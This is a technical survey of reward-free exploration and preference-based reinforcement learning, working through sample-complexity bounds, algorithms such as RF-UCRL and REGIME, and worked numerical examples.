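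Their example has five states. The agent starts in s₀, where it can choose between two actions, and it stays in any other state it reaches. Neither action leads to s₄. The best way to reach s₂ is the second action, which succeeds with probability 10⁻⁶. For δ = 10⁻⁵, s₁ and s₃ are significant, while s₂ and s₄ are not.

The agent does not need any information about insignificant states. There are at most SH combinations of state and step, any policy reaches each insignificant one with probability below δ, and a mistake there reduces the return by at most H. The total loss is therefore at most SH²δ. Jin and colleagues set δ = ε/(2SH²), which keeps this loss below ε/2.

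### An invented reward for every state

The exploration algorithm has two stages. The first builds a pool of policies:

1. For a state s and a step h, invent a reward that is 1 if the agent is in s at step h and 0 otherwise. A policy's value under this reward is the probability that it reaches s at that step.
2. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the invented reward for N₀ episodes, and keep all N₀ policies that it used along the way.
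3. Change each of these policies so that it picks a random action in s at step h.
4. Repeat this for every state and every step.

In the second stage, the agent runs N more episodes, each with a policy drawn at random from the pool. The resulting trajectories form the dataset. For the robot, there are 60 combinations of cell and step. For the top right cell after three moves, the agent would learn to go up once and then right twice, and would then try a random move.

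Let μₕ(s,a) be the probability that a trajectory in the dataset takes action a in state s at step h, and let Pₕ^π(s,a) be the same probability under a policy π. Jin and colleagues prove that if N₀ is large enough, then with high probability

max over π of Pₕ^π(s,a) / μₕ(s,a) ≤ 2SAH

for every action and every significant state. We can read the bound off the algorithm. A random draw picks a policy trained for this particular state and step with probability 1/(SH). On average, those policies reach the state at least half as often as the best possible policy. They then choose action a with probability 1/A. Multiplying the three factors gives 1/(2SAH) of the best achievable probability.

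For the robot, 2SAH is 480. If some policy can make a certain move in a certain cell at a certain step every time, at least one in 480 recorded trajectories will contain that move, on average. If the best policy can do this only 1% of the time, the guarantee falls to one in 48,000. Jin and colleagues get this proportionality by using the learning algorithm EULER, whose error shrinks when the best achievable value is small, so it stays accurate for states that are significant but hard to reach.

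In the planning phase, the agent estimates each transition probability by the observed frequency and passes the estimates to a standard planning method. With enough trajectories, the estimated model predicts the value of every policy under every reward to within ε. The model may underestimate the best policy's value by up to ε and overestimate the chosen policy's value by up to ε, and the planning method may add an error of up to ε, so the chosen policy's value is within 3ε of the optimum.

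If every feature lies between 0 and 1, the same guarantee covers the feature vectors, because each entry of φ(π) is the value of π under a reward equal to the corresponding feature. The recordings therefore determine each entry of φ(π) to within ε for all policies.

### The price of not knowing the reward

For small ε, the algorithm needs on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. Jin and colleagues also prove that any algorithm with the same guarantee needs at least on the order of H²S²A/ε² episodes. If the agent knows the reward, on the order of H²SA/ε² episodes are enough, which is smaller than that lower bound by a factor of S.

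To see where this factor comes from, suppose an action leads to one of 100 next states, each with a probability of about 1%, and the agent has tried it 10,000 times. If the agent knew in advance that 50 particular states are worth 1 and the others 0, it would only have to estimate one number, the probability of landing in one of those 50. Its typical error would be 0.005.

Now suppose an adversary who knows the true probabilities assigns the values afterwards. Each of the 100 estimates is off by about 0.001, some too high and some too low. The adversary can give the value 1 to exactly the states whose probability the agent has overestimated. The errors then add up instead of cancelling, and the agent overrates the action by about 0.04. The agent would have to try the action about 60 times as often to bring the error back down to 0.005.

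The proof by Jin and colleagues starts with a state that has 2n possible next states of nearly equal probability. To plan for any reward on those next states, an agent must have learned nearly the whole distribution over them, which takes on the order of nA/ε² trajectories. The proof then places n such starting states near the bottom of a binary tree. If there is a reward at one of them, every good policy must go there. Since the reward could be at any of them, the agent must have learned the transitions from all n, which takes on the order of n²A/ε² trajectories in total, with n proportional to S.

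These are worst cases for an agent that knows nothing about the transitions. If the robot knew that every move on its floor has a fixed result, it could learn them all by trying each of the four moves once in each of the five non-goal cells.

The lower bound may not apply to a hidden reward, which is usually a single function that people had in mind before the exploration began. The proof needs an agent that can plan for all possible rewards, and Jin and colleagues left open whether a number of episodes proportional to S would suffice for a single reward fixed in advance. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) cites a method that needs of order H⁵SA log N/ε² episodes if only N rewards are possible. To approximate every reward that is linear in d features, log N only has to grow in proportion to d, so a learner that knows the features can replace the extra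 factor S by roughly d.

### Going where the estimates are worst

The algorithm of Jin and colleagues solves a separate learning problem for each state and step. Kaufmann and colleagues instead let the agent keep track of how wrong its estimates could be and go wherever they could be most wrong. Without discounting, their algorithm, RF-UCRL, computes

Eₕ(s,a) = min{H − h, (H − h)√(2β/nₕ(s,a)) + Σ P̂ₕ(s'|s,a) max_b Eₕ₊₁(s',b)},

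where the sum runs over the next states s'. Here nₕ(s,a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s at step h, P̂ is the estimated transition probability, and β grows only logarithmically with the number of visits. The square root measures how little the agent knows about the immediate result of the action, and H − h is the largest return still at stake. The sum adds the uncertainty that lies further ahead.

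This formula contains no reward, but with high probability E bounds the error in the estimated value of every policy under every reward. The agent always takes the action with the largest E, and it stops when E at the start of the episode is at most ε/2. The estimated value of the best policy is then at most ε/2 too low, and that of any other policy is at most ε/2 too high, so the policy with the highest estimated value is ε-optimal.

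RF-UCRL needs on the order of H⁴SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes, where δ now stands for the probability of failure. The term S comes from β, which has to cover errors in the whole distribution over next states. Because S and log(1/δ) are added rather than multiplied, the extra episodes needed when the reward is unknown become negligible if δ is small enough. This is mostly of theoretical interest, because with 100 states δ would have to be below 10⁻⁴³. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the idea behind RF-UCRL to a 1994 algorithm by Claude-Nicolas Fiechter, which predates the reward-free problem and was meant to find a good policy for a single reward.

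"Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration" tests RF-UCRL in a corridor of 31 cells with a horizon of 20. The agent starts in the middle and moves left or right, and one move in ten goes the wrong way. An agent that moves at random reaches a given end about once in 2,500 episodes. RF-UCRL explored the whole corridor, and its estimate of the best achievable value was almost as good as that of an agent that could sample any transition at will. A related algorithm that was given the reward, which was at the right end, concentrated on that side and, with less to learn, reached the same accuracy in far fewer steps. However, its data would be of little use if the reward moved to the left end.

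### Large state spaces

Bounds that grow with the number of states S are useless if the states are camera images. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) assumes that both the reward and the transition probabilities are linear in d known features. This is a much stronger assumption than a linear reward alone, since the features must also contain enough information to predict the next state.

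Their agent rewards itself for uncertainty. For each state and action it computes the bonus

u(s,a) = β√(φ(s,a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s,a)), with Λ = I + Σ φφᵀ,

where the sum runs over the data collected so far at the same step. The bonus has a cap of H, and the agent uses u/H as its reward in the next episode. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the bonus becomes β/√(n + 1) after n visits, much like the square root in RF-UCRL. With shared features, it is also small for states that the agent has never seen but that resemble ones it knows well.

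The method needs on the order of d³H⁶/ε² trajectories, regardless of the number of states. The d³ factor makes it a poor choice for small tables. The robot's floor would need 24 features, so d³ would be 13,824, while S²A is only 144.

Wang and colleagues also study a weaker assumption, under which only the optimal action values Q* are linear in the features. They construct a deterministic environment in which the agent descends a binary tree. One of the 2^(H−2) final branches leads to a special state, where one of two actions leads to the goal. An agent without a reward will almost certainly miss the special state unless it tries a large share of the branches, and there are about 270 million of them when the horizon H is 30. The agent can later use the reward function to find the special state, but not to tell which action is right there, so it has to guess.

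In deterministic environments of this kind, an agent needs only polynomially many trajectories if it sees rewards while it explores or has a simulator that can start from any state. The example is artificial, but it is a good reason to ask some questions about the task before exploration ends.

### Sharper bounds

For problems with finitely many states and actions, *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) settled how the number of episodes needed depends on the horizon. If the transition probabilities can change from step to step, every algorithm needs at least order H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes in the worst case. RF-Express, an existing algorithm, matches this bound up to logarithmic factors.

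| Setting | Order of the trajectory count | Discussed by |
|---|---|---|
| Known reward, same transitions at every step | H²SA/ε² | Kaufmann and colleagues |
| Any reward, one learning problem per state and step | H⁵S²A/ε² | Jin and colleagues |
| Any reward, RF-UCRL | H⁴SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² | Kaufmann and colleagues |
| Any reward, best possible | H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² | Lazzati and colleagues |
| Linear transitions and rewards, uncertainty bonus | H⁶d³/ε² | Wang and colleagues |
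| Linear transitions and rewards, later algorithm | H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² | Lazzati and colleagues |

With the robot's horizon of 10, the best possible order is 100 times lower than the first algorithm's. Lazzati and colleagues had no matching lower bound for linear transitions, so it may be possible to improve on the last row.

Sometimes the agent can't explore and has to rely on trajectories that somebody else collected. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) studies this case for problems with finitely many states and actions. Its bound contains the factor 1/d_min in place of SA, where d_min is the probability of the rarest combination of state, action and step that the recorded policy can produce. If that combination occurs only once in a thousand episodes, the factor is 1,000.

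### Exploring to understand an expert

Inverse reinforcement learning also needs exploration if the observer doesn't know the environment. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that can take four paths to different objects while a person advises it. The person recommends the path to a carrot, although another path leads to a treasure. The person may well prefer the treasure but know it is very hard to reach. To interpret the advice, the agent has to find out how hard each path is.

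The AceIRL algorithm observes the expert's recommended action in every state it visits. It uses the number of visits to compute how uncertain the reward of each state and action still is, and adds up this uncertainty over future steps, as RF-UCRL does. A greedy version goes where the total is largest. The full version estimates how much the next batch of episodes would reduce the uncertainty, and ignores policies that are clearly bad under the rewards that still fit the observations. This requires solving a convex optimisation problem before each batch.

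If rewards lie between 0 and 1, both versions need at most on the order of H⁵SA/ε² samples. The full version can need fewer if the expert's action is clearly better than the alternatives everywhere. Lindner and colleagues counted how many samples each method needed to infer a reward that produced a policy with normalised regret below 0.4, where 0 is the best policy and 1 the worst.

| Environment | Random exploration | Greedy AceIRL | Full AceIRL |
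|---|---|---|---|
| Four paths, batches of 50 episodes | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
| Corridor of Kaufmann and colleagues, batches of 50 episodes | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |
| Small grid, batches of 1 episode | 45 | 46 | 48 |

On the small grid, deliberate exploration did not help. On the four paths, the greedy version did worse than random moves because it keeps heading for the same uncertain place throughout a batch, even after it has learned most of what it can there from the first few visits. With batches of 200 episodes, the greedy version needed 52,000 samples.

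In 2024, Lazzati and colleagues went further and explored the environment without using the expert's data at all. Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, takes a candidate reward and recordings of an expert, and estimates how far the expert falls short of the best achievable value under that reward. A small shortfall means the reward is compatible with the expert's behaviour. The algorithm estimates the expert's value from the recordings and the best achievable value from the reward-free exploration.

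For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that no method can explore with substantially fewer episodes in the worst case, even if it looks at the expert's data first. The same bound holds for planning under any reward. If the observer only wants to test a few candidate rewards, the extra factor of S disappears here too. In 2025, Lazzati and colleagues extended the method to experts who make mistakes, with the same number of episodes.

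This led them to propose objective-free exploration, in which the agent collects data before it knows what kind of problem it will have to solve. The problem could be planning for a given reward or testing rewards against an expert. They suggest that it could also be imitating an expert whose actions are hidden, but they leave the general question open.

Exploration doesn't remove the ambiguity in the expert's behaviour, however good the data are. In an example from Lazzati and colleagues, an expert chooses a muffin over a cake and a bad vegetable soup. The true rewards are 1 for the muffin, 0.99 for the cake and −1 for the soup. Under a candidate reward that swaps the values of the muffin and the cake, the expert's choice falls short of the best option by only 0.01. That seems right, because the expert barely prefers the muffin to the cake. But the shortfall is the same under a candidate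 that gives the muffin 0.99, the cake −1 and the soup 1, and an agent that optimised this candidate would choose the soup, which has the lowest true reward.

### Exploration with neural networks

An agent that controls a robot arm from joint angles hardly ever visits exactly the same state twice, so counting visits doesn't help it find new states. PEBBLE (Lee et al., 2021) uses distances between states instead. Before anyone gives feedback, it trains the agent to maximise the entropy of the states it visits, a measure of how varied they are. It estimates this entropy from the distance between each state and its nearest neighbours among earlier states, so the agent gets a larger reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited.

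This has some theoretical support in environments with finitely many states and actions. Jin and colleagues show that a policy that exactly maximises the entropy of the visited states would have similar coverage to their own mixture. Their guarantee for an earlier algorithm, which maximises this entropy only approximately, requires a number of trajectories that grows with S⁵.

PEBBLE's purpose is also narrower than theirs, since it collects varied states only to improve the first preference queries. Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE recalculates the rewards of all stored experience. The agent therefore learns its task partly from the unlabelled trajectories it recorded in the first phase, before anyone had described that task.

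Five years later, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, did without a separate exploration phase. Their agent starts with no trajectories and no pre-trained models, and it learns the environment and the reward at the same time. It trains several networks for each quantity it has to predict and treats their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Before each move, it imagines possible futures and gives each plan a score:

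- For each imagined step, the score includes the predicted reward, a bonus for uncertainty about the reward and a bonus for uncertainty about the next state.
- For the end of the plan, it includes the predicted value of continuing from there and a bonus for uncertainty about that value.

The agent executes the first action of the best plan and then plans again. It also chooses preference queries optimistically, favouring segments with high predicted reward and high uncertainty. When the label budget runs out, it stops planning and follows a policy it has learned in the meantime.

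Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten simulated manipulation tasks, such as opening a drawer or using a hammer, with labels computed from the true reward. Over a million steps of training, its success rate averaged 76.1%, compared with 60.8% and 61.6% for two methods that learn no model of the environment. The researchers also switched off parts of UBP2 to find out which ones mattered.

| Version of UBP2 | Average success rate |
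|---|---|
| Complete | 76.1% |
| No bonus for uncertainty about the reward | 75.5% |
| No bonus for uncertainty about the value | 74.3% |
| No bonus for uncertainty about the next state | 69.8% |
| No optimistic choice of queries | 69.3% |
| None of the four | 62.6% |

The bonus for uncertainty about the next state most closely resembles reward-free exploration, and removing it lowered performance by 6.3 points. Removing the bonus for uncertainty about the reward lowered performance by only 0.6 points, a difference too small to be meaningful with five runs per task. On one of the door-opening tasks, the version without the reward-uncertainty bonus did better, at 84.5% compared with 70.7%.

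An agent that learns from preferences still benefits from exploring parts of the environment that it can't predict, but it can do this while people are answering questions. The ablation study doesn't show whether UBP2 would learn faster after an initial exploration phase like PEBBLE's, because none of the nine versions tested has one. Exploring first also has an advantage when an agent must learn several tasks in the same environment, which tests on one task at a time can't show. UBP2 collects trajectories that tend to score highly under its current reward model, so a second task with a different reward may require new ones.

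### Language models that train without rewards

In 1929, the psychologist Hugh Blodgett let rats explore a maze without food. When he later put food in it, their performance improved abruptly. Edward Tolman called this latent learning and concluded that the rats had formed a map of the maze. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in language models.

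In ordinary training of this type, a model writes several answers to a question, and a program checks them. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. In the unrewarded phase, Xiong and colleagues skip the check and treat every answer as equally good, so training makes all sampled answers more likely, within limits on how far the model may change. They then train the model with rewards as usual.

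The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for four of the six models.

| Model | Before training | Unrewarded only | Rewarded only | Unrewarded, then rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.8% | 12.1% | 22.2% | 23.8% |
| Llama 8B | 9.4% | 22.3% | 40.6% | 41.3% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5% | 30.9% | 32.4% | 35.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 49.0% | 52.0% | 54.8% | 55.6% |

The unrewarded phase alone produces large gains for some models. On a set of school problems, Llama 8B's score rose from 23.0% to 64.4%. This phase doesn't use any information about which answers are correct, so it can't have taught the model to tell right answers from wrong ones. The model must already have been able to solve many of these problems, and the training made it do so more reliably. Unlike a rat that learns where the corridors lead by exploring a maze, the model only rereads its own answers and gets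 no new information from outside.

The evidence that an unrewarded phase improves later training is weaker. Across the six models, training with both phases beat rewarded training alone by 0.4 to 3.1 points. Qwen 1.5B gained the most, but 2.5 of its 3.1 points come from five more correct answers on two small competition benchmarks. Xiong and colleagues also report each model's best average score, which favours the method whose scores fluctuate more. They list 500 training steps for each kind of training, so the two-phase models trained for twice as long if they completed both.

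Their theorem also leaves open whether training improves the model. It assumes that the model writing the answers already gives relatively more probability to better words than a fixed reference model does, and concludes that training does not make the model worse than the reference. The reference is usually the starting model. In that case the two are identical at first, and the theorem is consistent with no improvement.

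The models also learned to operate apps and websites from screenshots. On one benchmark of multi-step tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model chose the right type of action 38.3% of the time before training, 67.3% after the unrewarded phase and 68.5% after both phases. With rewards alone it reached only 54.7%. The 7-billion-parameter version improved only from 55.7% to 57.7% in the unrewarded phase, and it got slightly worse on some other benchmarks.

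## Choosing trajectory pairs before asking for labels

An agent that has explored its environment without a reward can predict what any policy would do there, but not which outcome people would prefer. It can learn this by asking them to compare pairs of trajectories. In the scheme of Zhan and colleagues, the agent chooses all the pairs before people label any of them.

Statisticians call this an optimal design problem, in which an experimenter with a limited budget decides in advance which measurements to take. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) covers the case where people judge ready-made answers to a given list of questions. An agent's choice is harder because it can't pick trajectories from a list. It can only pick policies, run them and show people the resulting trajectories.

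### REGIME line by line

The algorithm REGIME takes as input known features φ, a policy class Π, a target accuracy ε and a number of comparisons N. Zhan and colleagues allow each step of an episode to have its own d weights, so θ and the feature vector φ(π) both have Hd entries, where H is the horizon.

1. Learn the transitions with a reward-free exploration method, such as that of Jin and colleagues. The learned model gives an estimate φ̂(π) of the feature vector of any policy.
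2. Start a record of coverage, the matrix Σ = λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ a positive number.
3. Find the two policies whose difference x = φ̂(π⁰) − φ̂(π¹) has the largest value of xᵀΣ⁻¹x.
4. Replace Σ by Σ + xxᵀ and go back to line 3, until there are N pairs of policies.
5. Run both policies of each pair once and record the two trajectories.
6. Show people all N pairs of trajectories and collect one label for each.
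7. Fit the weights θ̂ to the labels by maximum likelihood, within known bounds on the weights and returns.
8. Return the policy with the largest φ̂(π)·θ̂.

The agent acts in the environment only in lines 1 and 5. Lines 3 and 4 run in the learned model, so the agent has all the policy pairs before it records any of the trajectories that people will see. Lines 1 to 5 don't depend on the reward.

The quantity xᵀΣ⁻¹x measures how poorly the earlier pairs cover the difference x. In ordinary linear regression, it would be proportional to the variance of the predicted difference in return. REGIME therefore picks the two policies whose returns it could compare least reliably. After each round, the agent can update Σ⁻¹ with a short formula instead of inverting the matrix again, but finding the best pair among all policies is computationally intractable in general. Line 8 can use any good reinforcement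 learning algorithm to optimise the fitted reward.

### Two rounds by hand

Suppose two features describe a household robot's behaviour, the number of parcels it fetches and the number of plants it waters. Its three policies are "fetch", with feature vector (2, 0); "water", with (0, 1); and "rest", with (0, 0). If Σ starts as the identity, xᵀΣ⁻¹x is at first the squared length of x.

| Comparison | Difference x | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
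|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch and water | (2, −1) | 5 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Fetch and rest | (2, 0) | 4 | 1.33 | 0.57 |
| Water and rest | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

In round 1, the robot picks "fetch" and "water". Adding xxᵀ to the identity gives a matrix with rows (5, −2) and (−2, 2). Its inverse is 1/6 times the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (2, 5). The value for "fetch" and "rest" is now 2 × 2 × 2/6 = 1.33, the largest of the three, so the robot picks this pair in round 2.

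Changing the question makes sense because answers about "fetch" and "water" reveal only how much better two parcels are than one plant, while the second question shows whether fetching is better than resting. In round 3, two comparisons tie, so the robot could ask either. No value reaches zero, because noisy answers always leave some uncertainty.

### How many labels are enough

The main theorem uses two bounds. R is the greatest length of the feature vector φ(s,a) at any step, and B is the greatest length of the weight vector for one step. Zhan and colleagues prove that if λ is at least 4HR² and the agent has learned the transitions accurately enough, then a label count of order

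N = λκ²B²R²H⁴d² log(1/δ)/ε²

suffices, up to further logarithmic factors. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy that REGIME returns is then within ε of the best policy in Π. The number κ, which the next part defines, reflects how little a single answer may reveal. (The household example started with λ = 1 for simplicity, which is below what the theorem requires.)

The proof is easiest to follow when the agent knows the transitions exactly. Let π* be the best policy and π̂ the one REGIME returns, and let θ* be the true weights. Because π̂ is the best policy under the fitted weights θ̂, its true shortfall is at most

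(φ(π*) − φ(π̂))·(θ* − θ̂).

Errors in the weights therefore matter only in the direction in which these two policies differ. Write x for the policy difference and e for the error in the weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product is at most

√(xᵀΣ⁻¹x) × √(eᵀΣe),

where Σ is the matrix after all N rounds. One factor is the uncovered part of the policy difference, and the other is the reward error in the directions that the questions covered.

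The agent doesn't know π* while it picks its questions. But π* and π̂ were available in every round, and REGIME chose a pair that was at least as uncovered. Adding more pairs can only improve coverage, so in the end the uncovered part of x is no larger than the average over the chosen pairs. To see why this average shrinks, look at the determinant of Σ, which each round multiplies by 1 + xᵀΣ⁻¹x for the pair it adds. In the household example, it grows from 1 to 6 and then to 14, by factors of 1 + 5 and 1 + 1.33. As long as the features stay bounded, the determinant can't outgrow a fixed power of N. The factors must therefore approach 1 on average, and the uncovered part falls to at most

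√(2Hd log(1 + N/(Hd))/N).

Standard results on logistic regression bound the reward error √(eᵀΣe) by a quantity of order κBR√(λH³d), up to logarithmic factors, however many questions the agent asks. Since Σ grows as questions accumulate, this constant bound means the actual errors in the covered directions shrink. Multiplying the two factors gives a shortfall of order κBRH²d√(λ/N), and setting this equal to ε gives the label count above.

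People judge single trajectories, but Σ contains the average features of policies. The proof uses a lemma from *Dueling RL* to bound the effect of this difference. The proof must also account for errors in the estimated transitions. If the prediction of the next state is off by ε' at each step, the predicted distribution of states after h steps can be off by hε'. The agent must therefore make ε' smaller than ε by a factor of about 6BR√(H⁵d log N).

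REGIME can meet this guarantee without identifying θ*, because the ambiguity remaining after N rounds is mostly in directions where no two policies differ much.

### The cost of nearly certain answers

The slope of the logistic function is

σ'(x) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x)) = 1/(2 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ).

The slope σ'(x) measures how much the answers change when the difference in return, x, changes a little. The slope is 1/4 at a difference of 0 and about 1/3,000 at a difference of 8, which is the difference between the robot's detour and its ten bumps against the wall. The constant κ is the largest value of 1/σ'(x) over all differences in return that can occur.

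If returns lie between 0 and r_max, their differences lie between −r_max and r_max, so

κ = 2 + exp(r_max) + exp(−r_max).

Zhan and colleagues write 2r_max instead of r_max in both exponents, although they define κ over differences of at most r_max. Later in the paper they describe κ as growing like exp(r_max). The larger exponent would be right if returns could range from −r_max to r_max. All figures below use the direct calculation with r_max.

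Two other papers give results consistent with this formula. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that κ can exceed 22,028, the formula's value for a difference of 10. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the slope is at least e⁻ˢ/4 when differences go up to S, so κ is at most 4eˢ.

REGIME chooses its questions without using κ, but an engineer who wants the guarantee needs κ to decide how many questions to ask. The engineer therefore has to know an upper limit on the returns before anyone has revealed the reward.

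### Comparison with asking in every round

*Dueling RL*, by Aldo Pacchiano, Aadirupa Saha and Jonathan Lee, contains the closest earlier method. In every round, it finds the policies that could still be the best given the labels so far. It picks two of these whose difference is poorly covered, runs them and collects a label. When the transitions are known, it uses the same measure of coverage as REGIME, and otherwise it adds a bonus for policies whose outcomes it can't yet predict. REGIME searches all of Π because it has no labels yet to rule any policy out.

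Let S be the number of states and A the number of actions. Omitting B, R, H and logarithms, the total return that the method in *Dueling RL* loses over T rounds is at most of order

κd√T + S√(AdT).

Dividing by T gives the average loss per round. Reducing this average to ε requires T of order (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε², and each round uses a label.

| Method | Pairs of trajectories | Labels |
|---|---|---|
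| *Dueling RL* | (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² | (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² |
| REGIME | (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² | κ²d²/ε² |

The term S²Ad comes from learning the transitions. REGIME does this with the method of Jin and colleagues, which needs S²A/ε'² trajectories, and the extra factor of d appears because ε' has to be smaller than ε. The agent has to collect these trajectories, but nobody has to label them.

How much this saves depends on κ. The following table uses 100 states, 10 actions and 5 features, and leaves out the common factor 1/ε².

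| r_max | κ | Removed term S²Ad | Remaining term κ²d² | Label bound of *Dueling RL* relative to REGIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 500,000 | 650 | about 770 times as large |
| 3 | 22 | 500,000 | 12,000 | about 42 times as large |
| 5 | 150 | 500,000 | 570,000 | about 1.9 times as large |
| 10 | 22,028 | 500,000 | 12 billion | practically equal |

With r_max = 1, almost all the labels in the older bound are for learning the transitions, so REGIME removes nearly all of them. With r_max = 10, it removes only 0.004%. The two terms are equal at an r_max of about 4.9. This threshold rises slowly as the environment grows. With 1,000 states instead of 100, the removed term is 100 times as large, but κ only has to grow tenfold for the terms to be equal again, which takes an increase of 2.3 in r_max.

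These figures are useful for comparing the methods but not for planning a project. If we put H = 10, B = R = 1, r_max = 1 and ε = 0.1 into the full formula, we get about 26 billion labels, even without the logarithms and the unknown constant. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with 700 labels. The bound covers the worst case, and its H⁵ factor (four powers in the formula and one in λ) comes partly from giving every step its own weights.

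The comparison is also between two upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that the older method would need 770 times as many labels on any particular task. Unlike REGIME, the older method limits the return that the agent loses while learning, and it allows rewards that depend on the trajectory as a whole instead of adding up step by step.

*Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) extended learning with labels requested every round from tables and linear features to much more general classes of functions. Zhan and colleagues argue that REGIME has a similar advantage in this more general setting, because only its exploration has to handle complicated transitions.

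### What it costs to fix the questions in advance

κ describes the least informative question anyone could ask, and one might hope that REGIME would avoid such questions. But its rule favours them. It looks for large differences in features, and policies with very different features often have very different returns.

Suppose the robot on the six-cell floor can choose only among the detour, the straight route and the ten bumps, and Σ starts as the identity. The squared length of the difference is 5 between the detour and the straight route, 37 between the detour and the bumps, and 66 between the straight route and the bumps. The rule therefore first pairs the straight route with the bumps. It then pairs the detour with the bumps, followed by the straight route with the bumps again.

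The returns in these comparisons differ by 7, 8 and 7. At a difference of 7, a person who follows the Bradley–Terry model would choose the bumps only about once in 1,100 answers. The robot would learn very little except that bumping into walls is bad. What it should do depends on whether the detour is better than the straight route, and it doesn't ask that until the fourth round.

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) addresses this problem by weighting each question by the slope σ' at the estimated difference in return. It notes that designs based on the unweighted sum of the products xxᵀ aren't guaranteed to be optimal. With the robot's true weights, comparing the detour with the straight route would get a value of 5 × 0.197 ≈ 0.98 in the first round, compared with 0.06 for the straight route and the bumps and 0.01 for the detour and the bumps. The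 robot would therefore start with the most useful question. But this weighting requires an estimate of the reward, which REGIME doesn't have when it draws up its list.

Methods that wait for each answer before choosing the next question can build such an estimate as they go. *CRED* (2026) also assumes a reward that is linear in trajectory features, but it keeps a probability distribution over the weights and updates it after each answer before picking the next question. It can also change the environment used for that question.

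The benefit of waiting can be very large in theory. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, study a language model that writes two responses to a prompt and receives a preference label. If the model always competes against a weak opponent, it wins nearly every comparison even when its responses are far from the best, so the labels hardly show how to improve. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore replaces the opponent at intervals with the policy it has just learned. Each replacement improves the opponent by at least a constant amount, and after about R_max replacements the comparisons are close enough to be informative. (R_max is the range of possible rewards.)

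The label count of SE-POPO grows with R_max⁷ instead of exponentially. At a range of 10, R_max⁷ is 10 million, while κ² is about 490 million. At a range of 5, R_max⁷ is larger, at about 78,000 compared with 23,000 for κ². The hidden constants may shift the crossover substantially. The proof also covers only single responses, where the model can write any text, and it assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features. Some agents face the additional problem of having to reach distant states before they can show them to anyone.

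A sharper analysis can also weaken the dependence on κ. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' own algorithm uses answers from earlier rounds, and their bound on the error of its fitted weights has a factor of √κ where Zhan and colleagues' bound has κ. This gives a label count of order κd³/ε². With 5 features and r_max = 10, κd³ is about 2.8 million, compared with 12 billion for κ²d². At r_max = 1, the two are almost equal.

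Their bound on the weights applies to the maximum-likelihood fit, so it would probably also improve the guarantee for REGIME, to about κd²/ε². In the example with r_max = 10, the remaining term would then be about 550,000, close to the 500,000 that REGIME removes. The table above may therefore understate how often learning the transitions without labels is worthwhile.

### Linear transitions

The bound on the number of trajectories grows with the square of the number of states. Zhan and colleagues remove this dependence for linear environments, where both the transition probabilities and the reward are linear in the known features.

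REGIME uses the learned transitions mainly to compute each policy's feature vector φ(π), so an agent that can estimate φ(π) another way doesn't need to learn the transitions. Each entry of φ(π) is the value of π under an invented reward that equals one feature at one step and zero at all other steps.

In the linear version, the agent first collects K trajectories using its uncertainty as the reward, as in the method of Wang and colleagues. It then uses least squares to estimate the value of each policy under each of the Hd invented rewards, working backwards from the last step. The remaining lines are essentially the same, except that in line 8 the agent also uses the least-squares estimates to compare policies.

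The label count is still κ²d²/ε². The number of trajectory pairs is of order (d⁵ log 𝒩 + κ²d²)/ε², where 𝒩 is the number of policies needed to approximate every policy in Π closely. If Π consists of policies that choose actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of a linear function of the features, log 𝒩 grows roughly in proportion to d, and Π contains a policy within ε of the best one overall. The number of pairs then grows as about d⁶ and doesn't depend on the number of states.

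With 5 features, d⁶ is about 16,000, well below the 500,000 for a table of 100 states, but with 50 features it is about 16 billion. The omitted powers of H are also higher than before, with a factor of H⁹ in the number of exploration trajectories before counting log 𝒩. The linear version is therefore useful when a few features describe a very large environment, but not when the features just list the states.

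### Asking about actions instead of trajectories

When an agent can earn up to 1 at each of 100 steps, r_max is 100 and κ is about 10⁴³. People could not provide enough labels to satisfy the bound. Zhan and colleagues therefore propose a version in which people compare two actions in the same state.

They assume that a person prefers action a¹ to action a⁰ with probability σ(A*(s,a¹) − A*(s,a⁰)), where the advantage A* is zero for the best action and negative for worse ones. Let B_adv be the size of the largest advantage. The constant κ then gives way to

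κ_adv = 2 + exp(B_adv) + exp(−B_adv).

If the agent can recover from any mistake with a loss of at most 2 units of reward, κ_adv is about 9.5, even if the whole episode is worth 100.

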